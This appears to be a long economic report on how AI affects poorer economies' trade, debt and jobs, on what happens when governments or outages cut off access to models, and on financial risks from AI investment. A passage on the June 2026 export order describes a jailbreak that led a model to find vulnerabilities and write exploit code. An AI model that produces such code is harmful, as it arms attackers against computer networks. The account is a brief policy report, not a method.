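A weaker currency helps exporters of clothes or tourism, and would normally help service exporters too, but it can't close a large price gap with AI. If the currency loses a fifth of its value, staff who used to cost a foreign client $100 now cost $80. That price may win clients back from another country, but not from AI that costs $20.

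The weaker currency also makes dollar debts harder to repay. A dollar now costs 25 per cent more in local money, so foreign debt worth 40 per cent of output grows to 50 per cent. If the government owes half of that debt and pays 5 per cent interest, its yearly interest bill rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent of output. It also loses about 0.5 per cent of output in taxes on wages, if nearly all the lost export income went to staff. For a government that collects 15 per cent of output in tax, the extra interest and lost tax together equal a twentieth of its revenue. Most finance ministries could cope with that, but it would become destabilising if frightened lenders refused to renew the debt.

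Borrowing may get more expensive for countries that adopt AI late. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models economies that adopt AI at different times. In the model, richer economies adopt early and grow faster at once, while poorer ones adopt later and at first face rising costs of capital. Che and colleagues describe the resulting divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting.

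Another model gives the opposite result for currencies. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect AI to make rich countries much more productive in services they rarely trade, such as health care and education. Those services become cheaper, and rich countries' currencies fall modestly in real terms against those of poorer countries. Poorer countries would then find dollar debts easier to repay, but their exporters would find it harder to compete. The model leaves out clients who replace outsourced staff with AI, so it is a poor guide to a country that depends on call centres.

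So far, lost exports are a much bigger danger than the cost of imported AI. Quach and Huang's *AI-as-a-Service* (2026) estimates that the Philippines spends up to $583 million a year on OpenAI's services. The estimate divides OpenAI's revenue between countries by web traffic, as if users everywhere paid the same, which probably overstates spending in poorer countries, but it also leaves out every other AI supplier. The Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue was $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Losing 1.5 per cent of that revenue would cost the country about as much as its whole OpenAI bill.

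### Countries that host chips and countries that rent them

Very few countries host much AI hardware. Quach and Huang put the American share of computing power at the largest AI sites at 98 per cent in July 2026, and its share of a broader set of chip clusters at about 81 per cent in mid-2025. Southeast Asia had 0.2 per cent of the broader set.

A country that hosts a data centre can tax its land, its electricity and the profits of the local company that runs it, because the data centre can't move quickly. However, the local company may report very little profit. Suppose the data centre costs 100 a year to run, its foreign parent pays the local company 105 for the service, and the parent sells the resulting AI services for 300. With a 20 per cent tax on the local company's profit of 5, the host collects 1. The other 195 from those sales is income for the parent, which pays its tax elsewhere.

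The host country could ask for more once the company has paid for a building, because the company would then find it hard to leave. But chips become obsolete within years, and the company can put the next ones in a neighbouring country that offers a tax holiday. The host also gets little of the expertise. Quach and Huang count about $286 billion of cross-border investment that companies announced in AI-related industries in East and Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025. About 95 per cent was for factories and data centres, and less than 1 per cent was for research and development.

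Countries that rent all their computing abroad have even less to tax. They can charge sales tax on AI subscriptions, which their own citizens and firms will mostly pay, or withhold a share of payments that go abroad. In the example of the firm, a 10 per cent tax on the 20 spent on imported AI raises 2, but the government has lost 20 in wage taxes, so it would need a rate of 100 per cent to replace the lost revenue.

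Tax officials may not even see the payments. If a firm in Singapore pays Amazon's local subsidiary in Singapore dollars, the purchase does not appear in the trade statistics, although the subsidiary may later send money abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz favour a global tax regime that would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders. (A later section covers taxes on the use of AI.)

Countries that make AI hardware have done much better. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the top exporters, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. A war was hurting energy importers at the time, so AI may not explain the whole difference. These exporters also depend on other countries continuing to build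 data centres. Still, their success shows that a country can gain a lot from AI without owning a leading model.

### How much the income gap might widen

Cerutti and colleagues estimated how much AI would add to each region's output after ten years:

| Region | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
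| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The assumed rise in American productivity from AI over the decade is 1.5 per cent in the low scenario and 4.3 per cent in the high one. Each region's boost is the American figure adjusted for how many people work in jobs that AI can affect and how well prepared the region is. Preparedness is measured by an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries 0.35.

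Both scenarios assume that everyone can get the technology. In a third scenario, restrictions halve the productivity boost in low-income and emerging economies other than China, which lowers their output by about one percentage point on average. In a fourth, each poorer country's preparedness rises to the level of the best in its group. This narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, but most of it remains.

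These effects are small. In the high scenario, American output relative to that of low-income countries rises by only 2.6 per cent in ten years (1.054 ÷ 1.027 ≈ 1.026). Low-income countries could offset that rise by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year, and it is far smaller than the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations.

But the IMF model leaves out unemployment, the replacement of workers and foreign ownership of firms, which are some of the main reasons a country might lose from AI. Even its high scenario falls far short of AGI. The model is useful for estimating the effects of moderately helpful AI, but it is weak evidence against Korinek and Stiglitz's fear.

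UNDP is more optimistic than the IMF about growth, but also more worried about the gap between countries. It suggests that widespread use of AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, this would raise output by about 22 per cent, seven times the IMF's high estimate for emerging Asia. A country that started five years late would end the decade about 10 per cent behind one that started on time. Many poor countries seem likely to start late, since close to 5 per cent of people use AI in many low-income countries, compared with about two in three in some rich ones.

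The title of UNDP's article *The Next Great Divergence* refers to the nineteenth century. The article describes almost no income gap between regions in 1800 and a very large one by 1900. AI might cause a similar divergence, but UNDP's growth figure does not show that it will, because the figure describes what AI could add and not how countries would share it.

### What has happened to call centres

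Call centres are a good test because AI can already do much of the work and many poorer countries export call-centre services. In October 2026, the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs published *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which puts employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

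The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times. That is equal to roughly 3 per cent of the wider outsourcing industry's workforce of about 1.9 million.

Both figures can be right, because the Philippine total includes IT and back-office work and because an industry can shrink worldwide while moving to cheaper countries. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries. A bank that dismisses 1,000 agents in Ohio might use a chatbot for most of their work and hire 300 people in Manila for the rest.

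AI can also make foreign workers easier to hire. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across countries "when language can be traded more seamlessly". Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent.

The Philippines has grown recently, but its outlook is weaker. Quach and Huang report that by 2024, new job advertisements in IT and outsourcing had fallen to less than half their 2022 peak. The industry association has also cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below current employment. The end of the pandemic boom may explain part of the fall in advertisements, but the association's lower target suggests it does not expect the earlier growth to return.

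Freelance work has changed faster. Quach and Huang cite studies that found demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms fell 20 to 50 per cent below its trend after ChatGPT appeared. American firms that had relied heavily on online contractors cut their spending on them and spent only a small fraction of the savings on AI. This resembles the bottom row of the table above, where foreign customers keep the 80.

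The early stages of Korinek and Stiglitz's mechanism might well look like this, but economies can usually absorb a 5 per cent fall over almost three years. Pay may also fall before unemployment rises. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who left call centres found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Could cheap expertise help poorer countries catch up?

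The strongest reason for optimism is that poorer countries are short of the expertise that AI makes cheap. A district with one doctor for 50,000 people gains far more from a good diagnostic assistant than a city full of specialists does. Countries that import software, engineering or medical advice will also pay less for these imports, which improves their terms of trade. In the most hopeful scenario in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026), a person's location no longer limits their access to expert knowledge.

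Some uses of AI in these countries are promising. According to UNDP, Bhutan is testing AI tutors in schools, and flood forecasts in northeast India have become twice as accurate. In Mongolia, AI credit scoring has helped nearly 4,000 businesses get more than $70 million in small loans. Countries have skipped stages of development before. Kenya's M-Pesa, for example, brought mobile payments and savings to places with no bank branches. The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully improve productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

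Cheap AI is of little use to people without internet access. The Center for Global Development puts internet access at 27 per cent in low-income countries and 93 per cent in high-income ones. Fixed broadband costs 31 per cent of average monthly income in low-income countries and 1 per cent in high-income ones. Mobile phones can help, as they did in Kenya, but a clinic still needs reliable electricity.

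The benefits of AI also depend on institutions. Lechuga López and Lara point out that an AI system could design an excellent medical programme and achieve nothing if the local health service cannot carry it out. They also worry about people with no digital records. If AI decides who gets a loan, a street trader with no record of sales may be refused, and so never build up the record that would have got the loan approved. Mongolia's experience shows that AI can also bring credit to small businesses, but only if the system has data on them.

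*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) offers evidence that access to technology is not enough for poorer countries to catch up. It found that countries have narrowed their gaps in schooling and capital more readily than their gaps in productivity. The expected time for a country to leave the lowest productivity group was about 65 years if its human capital was below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it was above. These figures describe the past, when people had to learn to use each new technology largely by themselves. Imam and Temple accept that AI could help poorer countries catch up if it makes that learning easier, but they expect it to reinforce existing gaps if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms.

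The balance of gains and losses will differ from country to country. A poor farming country has few call-centre jobs to lose and much to gain from better medical advice. The Philippines has many more of those jobs to lose, and the people who lose them will often not be the ones who benefit from cheaper diagnosis. Either country could also come to rely on a model that its supplier can withdraw.

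## When a supplier or government cuts off access

A firm that adopts AI successfully often cancels the software it used before and loses the people who knew how to do the work. If it then loses access to the AI, it is worse off than a rival that never adopted it. OECD's *AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs* (2026) lists an anonymous, unverified report of a software company that kept only eight developers because executives thought Anthropic's Fable 5 model could handle most tasks. Such a company could do very little if it lost access to the model.

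### How much a cut-off costs

The damage to one firm depends on four quantities. Let s be the share of its output that relies on the model, D the length of the cut-off in days, T the number of days the firm needs to switch to a substitute, and q how well the substitute does the work, where 1 means equally well. If the firm manages to switch before the model returns, its loss in days of normal output is:

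loss = s × [T + (1 − q) × (D − T)]

The dependent work stops completely for T days, then continues at a lower level. Here are some invented cases in which 40 per cent of output relies on the model and the cut-off lasts 90 days:

| What the firm has to do | Days to switch | Quality of substitute | Days of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a similar model it has already tested | 1 | 95% | 2.2 |
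| Adapt its work to a weaker model | 10 | 80% | 10.4 |
| Rehire and retrain people | 60 | 70% | 27.6 |

A firm that sells $1 million a day would lose between $2.2 million and $27.6 million. If it kept paying all its usual costs, the larger loss would wipe out a year's profit at a 7 per cent margin.

A disruption at one firm hardly affects the national economy, because the firm's customers can go to a rival. Switching doesn't help when the rivals use the same model. If firms that produce 10 per cent of national output all have to adapt to a weaker model, as in the middle row, national output for the quarter falls by 1.2 per cent.

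The other AI suppliers may not have enough spare compute for every firm that wants to switch. If they can take on only a third of these firms, and the rest wait the full 90 days, the average loss rises to 27.5 days and the fall in national output to 3.1 per cent. By comparison, American output fell by a little over 2 per cent in the worst quarter of the 2008 financial crisis. Even the higher figure leaves out the effect on other businesses that depend on these firms, which would be severe if the firms ran payments or hospitals.

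### Nineteen days in June 2026

In June 2026, the American government became the first to apply export controls to a commercial AI model that customers were already using. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks.

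At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required it to block all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). France 24's *At the mercy of Silicon Valley* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

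The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered all foreigners worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

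The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds are weak, because the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

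The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile foreigners could use the same method to attack computer networks.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. If the finding is right, the order did little for security, because foreign hackers could use Kimi instead.

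On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that this first group was more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. By then Anthropic was training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The day before, Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

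### The reaction at the G7

The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies began a summit in Evian, France, three days after the order. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the American admission that frontier models can be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that "we won't buy" these companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The allies then suggested a scheme to give trusted countries or companies access to the best American models.

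Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that European politicians were wrong to speak of a "kill switch", because the order may have been a response to a real security problem, proportionate or not, and was not a deliberate move against Europe. The events fit this reading fairly well, since American customers also lost Fable 5 and the government relented within three weeks. But a German engineering firm loses the same amount of work whatever the motive. The motive matters mostly for predicting how often cut-offs will happen and whether a future government might threaten one to win a trade dispute.

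A cut-off aimed only at foreigners may also become easier. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known its customers' citizenship, and expects that AI suppliers may have to start collecting this information. In June, the American government shut out its own companies along with everyone else's, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. With nationality checks, it could keep foreigners out for much longer with less harm to American firms. Such a cut-off would still hurt American AI companies' sales, as Macron warned. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually move to homegrown models, but added that Europe has "no real answer" of its own.

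### What customers lost

Customers' losses from the shutdown were probably small, though nobody seems to have published a measurement of them. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) attributes the limited immediate impact to Fable 5 having been available for only three days. Forrester thought that most large companies had not yet built the model into their products.

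Suppose a firm that was unusually fast to adopt Fable 5 had moved 5 per cent of its output to the model by 12 June, and could switch immediately to Opus 4.8, which did the work 90 per cent as well. Over 19 days, the firm would have lost about a tenth of one day's output. The loss would have been far larger if the order had covered every Claude model, or if it had come after firms had spent two years cutting staff because of Fable 5.

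The published financial estimates are predictions about Anthropic's own share price, so they reveal almost nothing about damage to its customers. The forecaster FutureSearch lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days ahead to about $627 billion because of the ban, then raised it to about $720 billion once the ban ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The risk remains. In October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned that government actions could cause revenue losses and business disruption.

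The episode shows that a government can withdraw a frontier model worldwide in an evening, but it is very weak evidence about the effects of a long withdrawal.

### Government control of new releases

The American government has since regularly helped decide who gets new models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

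In early August, officials finished the framework that the June executive order had called for, but they did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a 30-day government review before a model's release, during which developers must store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a company can hardly treat the process as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

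In October, Adam Conner, who wrote that article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to leaving the process to the White House's discretion.

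For a foreign economy, a delayed release is much less dangerous than a withdrawal, since no firm has replaced staff with a model it has never used. A delay of a few weeks would mostly give the approved companies a head start. Review before release might also make withdrawals rarer, if it catches problems like the Amazon jailbreak early. But foreign firms are not allowed to read the review criteria, so they cannot plan around them.

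### When the supplier fails by accident

Accidents can also cut off access, and they happen more often than orders like the one in June. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault occurred at the northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company. Two automated processes were updating the internet address records for a major database service, and one overwrote the other's changes. This left the service with no address, so other programs could not find it.

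Engineers restored the record in under three hours. Full recovery took about 15 hours, because other Amazon systems relied on the database and had built up a backlog. Snapchat, the payments app Venmo, the British bank Lloyds and the AI search company Perplexity all had problems. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The true cost was probably higher, because many policies pay nothing for the first several hours of an outage.

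Most firms can catch up after a fifteen-hour outage, but the accident is a warning that fallbacks may fail too. In June 2026, Fable 5's users could go back to an older Claude model, but an older model is no help if it runs in the data centre that has failed. Even a second AI company's model might be down if both companies rent from the same cloud.

### Several suppliers, and people who remember the job

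The cheapest defence is to be ready to switch to another company's model. Forrester recommends listing every process that depends on a particular model, building software that can redirect the work to another model, and testing the alternatives in advance. This takes substantial engineering effort, because a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another.

The earlier table gives a rough idea of how much to spend on preparation. Testing a similar model in advance cut the loss from 10.4 days of output to 2.2. For a firm that sells $1 million a day and sees a 5 per cent chance each year of a 90-day cut-off, this is worth about $410,000 a year, enough to pay a few engineers. A small firm with a hundredth of the sales could justify only $4,100 a year, so it will probably depend on its software vendors to prepare.

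A second supplier is less useful when a government cuts off access. Gartner names other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini as alternatives to Fable 5, all from American companies. The US government restricted models from two of these three companies within two weeks. Forrester suggests a supplier from another region as a backup, but warns against moving everything to one, since European and Chinese governments could also restrict their companies' models.

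Gartner also warns that some work will have to "fail back" to humans, because no other model can do it. A firm can prepare by keeping some of the staff whose work AI has taken over. In the earlier example, where a firm replaced staff costing 100 with AI costing 20, keeping a tenth of the staff would cost 10, an eighth of the savings. They could handle only the most urgent tasks, but they could also train new people, which could shorten the worst phase of a cut-off by weeks. Most firms will be tempted not to keep these staff, especially if their competitors don't.

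### Downloaded models and domestic compute

Nobody can switch off a model that a firm has downloaded and runs on its own machines. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models in this way. A firm that does this accepts a somewhat weaker model, maintains it without much help, and pays for chips that may sit idle if the model is only a reserve. This is usually worthwhile for routine work, but not for work that only the best models can do.

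Downloading an open-weight model does not fully protect a firm that rents the chips to run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on these models at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one. A French hospital that runs a downloaded model in an American company's cloud could still lose the use of it overnight.

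The risk of losing access is the main argument for sovereign AI programmes, in which governments pay for domestic data centres and sometimes domestic models. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, responded to the June order by calling for more European data centres, chip factories and power supply. He estimates that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Macron promised more money for French AI, and the European Commission had announced plans to support European AI earlier that month. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that European governments disagree about how much to spend.

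Matching the frontier would be extremely expensive. In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. India's national programme, approved in 2024, had a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years.

A country needs much less than this to keep essential services running on open-weight models during a cut-off. The €20 billion is about 0.1 per cent of the European Union's yearly output. The worst national case above, a 3.1 per cent fall for one quarter, would cost about 0.8 per cent of a year's output. A fund that prevented that whole loss would pay for itself if the chance of such a cut-off during the chips' useful life were more than about one in seven. In practice it would prevent only part of the loss, and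 electricity and staff cost extra. But researchers and businesses could use the chips every day, so the fund need not pay for itself as insurance alone.

Domestic data centres still contain mostly American-designed chips. An export ban would leave those chips running but prevent their replacement, and they become obsolete within years. A sovereign programme of this kind therefore makes the loss gradual, which is valuable because it gives firms time to adapt and governments time to negotiate. Full independence would require a domestic chip industry, and even China has not yet built one that meets the American standard.

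### What a contract can guarantee

Gartner advises companies to check what their contracts promise about a model's availability, since most were not written to cover a government suspension. Many contracts also excuse the supplier when events outside its control prevent it from delivering. A customer could ask for better terms, such as a refund, a promise to keep older models running, or help moving to a competitor.

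Refunds would cover only a small part of a customer's losses. The firm with $1 million of daily sales that needs ten days to adapt to a weaker model would lose about $4.7 million of output in a 19-day cut-off. If it pays $20,000 a day for AI, a refund of its fees for that period would be $380,000. A supplier could promise full compensation, but it would have to charge much more for the service, and it might be unable to pay if thousands of customers claimed at once.

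A private contract cannot oblige a supplier to break the law. Forrester notes that a supplier may not even be allowed to warn its customers. Only the government that controls the supplier can credibly promise not to cut off a foreign country, so some proposals would guarantee access by treaty.

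## Financial markets that depend on a few AI companies

A country can depend on AI companies without using their products if its pension funds own their shares and its lenders hold their debt. If those companies disappoint investors, people who have never used a chatbot could lose savings or jobs. Lenders could also lose money if AI works so well that it drives their other borrowers out of business.

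### Share prices and household wealth

Seven companies at the centre of the AI buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the rest of the American stock market has risen by about half. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, gives these figures and attributes about two-fifths of the whole market's gain to the seven. This implies that they now make up about a quarter of the value of all American public companies. Of every $100 of shares in 2022, about $14 would have been in the seven companies and would now be worth $43, while the other $86 would be worth $129.

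In October 2025 the IMF found that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more concentrated than during the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). Seven technology giants, including Apple and Tesla, then made up about a third of the index. Someone saving $100 a month in a fund that tracked it was putting about $33 into those seven companies, perhaps without realising. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) reported that some American share prices were close to their dot-com peak relative to earnings, but said AI might transform the economy enough to justify them.

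When share prices fall, people feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026, before prices partly recovered. If a $4 trillion loss had lasted, American households had borne two-thirds of it, and they had cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would have fallen by $80 billion, or about a quarter of one per cent of American output. A loss three times as large would have cut spending by about 0.7 per cent of output, enough to slow the economy noticeably but not to cause a deep recession by itself. The real effect could be smaller, because wealthy people own most shares and many can absorb a loss without spending less, though they also account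 for much of the country's spending.

### How much the boom has added to output

American spending on data centres and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Some of this would have happened without the AI boom, so Furman counts only the spending above its 2015 to 2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this additional spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to output in Taiwan or South Korea but not in the United States.

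Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy, to estimate the effects of the extra spending. He estimated that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the accompanying rise in share prices increased these effects to 0.6 per cent and 0.3 points, so higher share prices added about as much to GDP as the buildout did.

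In the model, if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession". One reason the effect would be limited is that the boom has raised interest rates and so held back other activity. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Lower rates would help housing and ordinary business investment recover.

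Furman presents this as one model's result, not as definitive. The model treats a fall in share prices as roughly the reverse of a rise, but a fall can cause bankruptcies, which have no equivalent when prices rise. A crash could do much more harm than the boom did good if it left borrowers unable to repay their debts. The damage would therefore depend heavily on how much debt financed the boom and who holds it.

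### From profits to borrowed money

Until recently, the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet increased their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In 2026 it should exceed $800 billion and, for the first time, be more than their combined operating cash flow.

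Hyperscalers are borrowing to cover the difference. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The IMF puts their share at 10 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

Bonds are the most visible form of hyperscaler borrowing, but a hyperscaler can also ask investors to set up a separate company that borrows money, builds a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler. The separate company's debt may not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, even though the hyperscaler's rent repays it.

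Lenders could lose billions of dollars if the tenant of an AI campus leaves early. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, including $27 billion for computing equipment. In a hypothetical case, lenders provide $33 billion and investors provide $8 billion. The tenant leaves after three years, when the owner has repaid $5 billion of the loan and still owes $28 billion. If the used equipment sells for 30 per cent of its original cost and the buildings and power supply keep their full value, the sale raises $22 billion. The investors lose everything and the lenders lose $6 billion. A guarantee from the hyperscaler would protect the lenders by shifting their loss to the hyperscaler.

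The Bank of England estimates that these obligations total slightly more than $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The estimate covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The total is about five times the 2026 capital spending of the five companies that Van Nieuwerburgh studied. Much of the money will buy things the companies expect to use, and some of the guarantees may never cost them anything, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

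AI developers have also made very large spending commitments. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

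A company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year could outgrow such a bill quickly. But quarterly growth had slowed to about 47 per cent, from about 144 per cent the quarter before, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Even 47 per cent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. The commitments would become dangerous if growth stopped soon, and suppliers that had counted on the money would also be hurt.

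### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Some companies that supply AI developers have also invested in them. In a typical circular deal, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $30 billion of its chips. The developer gets money it might struggle to raise elsewhere, and the chip maker can show its shareholders large orders.

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 deals since 2023 in which investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and received $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. According to Stan, a handful of the financed companies received most of the money and made most of the commitments.

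If the developer in the example fails, the chip maker loses both its $10 billion investment and $30 billion of expected sales. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses its value just when the investor's income falls. An ordinary shareholder in the developer would lose only their investment.

Circular deals can reflect real demand. A chip maker may know better than a bank which developers are likely to succeed, and the developer it funds may have plenty of paying customers. But outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips the developer would have bought with its own money, so the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that the underlying demand is hard to judge.

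### Two opposite shocks

If AI earns less than investors expect, shareholders in the AI companies and their chip suppliers would lose money first. Lenders to data centres would be next, especially those that financed smaller cloud companies, which have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers. Countries that export AI hardware would lose orders. Software companies and call centres might benefit, because slow progress in AI would give them more time to adapt.

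If AI succeeds quickly, AI companies can probably pay their debts, but other borrowers may not be able to. A software firm whose customers can now write their own programs could default, and so could an office worker who has lost a well-paid job, as in CitriniResearch's fictional crisis. Banks judged loans to these workers safe because, in the past, most people who lost such jobs soon found similar ones.

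A bank with $100 billion of mortgages might hold $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If a tenth of the mortgages are owed by people who lose their jobs to AI, half of those people default, and the bank recovers 70 per cent of each defaulted loan, it loses $1.5 billion. That is almost a fifth of its capital, even if it has lent nothing to AI companies.

| Investment | If AI earns too little | If AI succeeds quickly |
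|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies and chip makers | Large losses | Probably gains |
| Loans to data centres | Losses if tenants leave | Mostly safe |
| Loans to software and outsourcing firms | Mostly safe | Losses |
| Mortgages of office workers | Losses if a recession follows | Losses if displaced workers stay out of well-paid jobs |
| Debt of countries that export office services | Losses mainly through higher borrowing costs | Losses as exports and tax revenue fall |

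An investor who owns both AI shares and loans to software firms has some protection, since one may gain when the other loses. A government with a stake in AI companies would have similar protection if rapid automation reduced its tax revenue, but would lose money if the boom failed.

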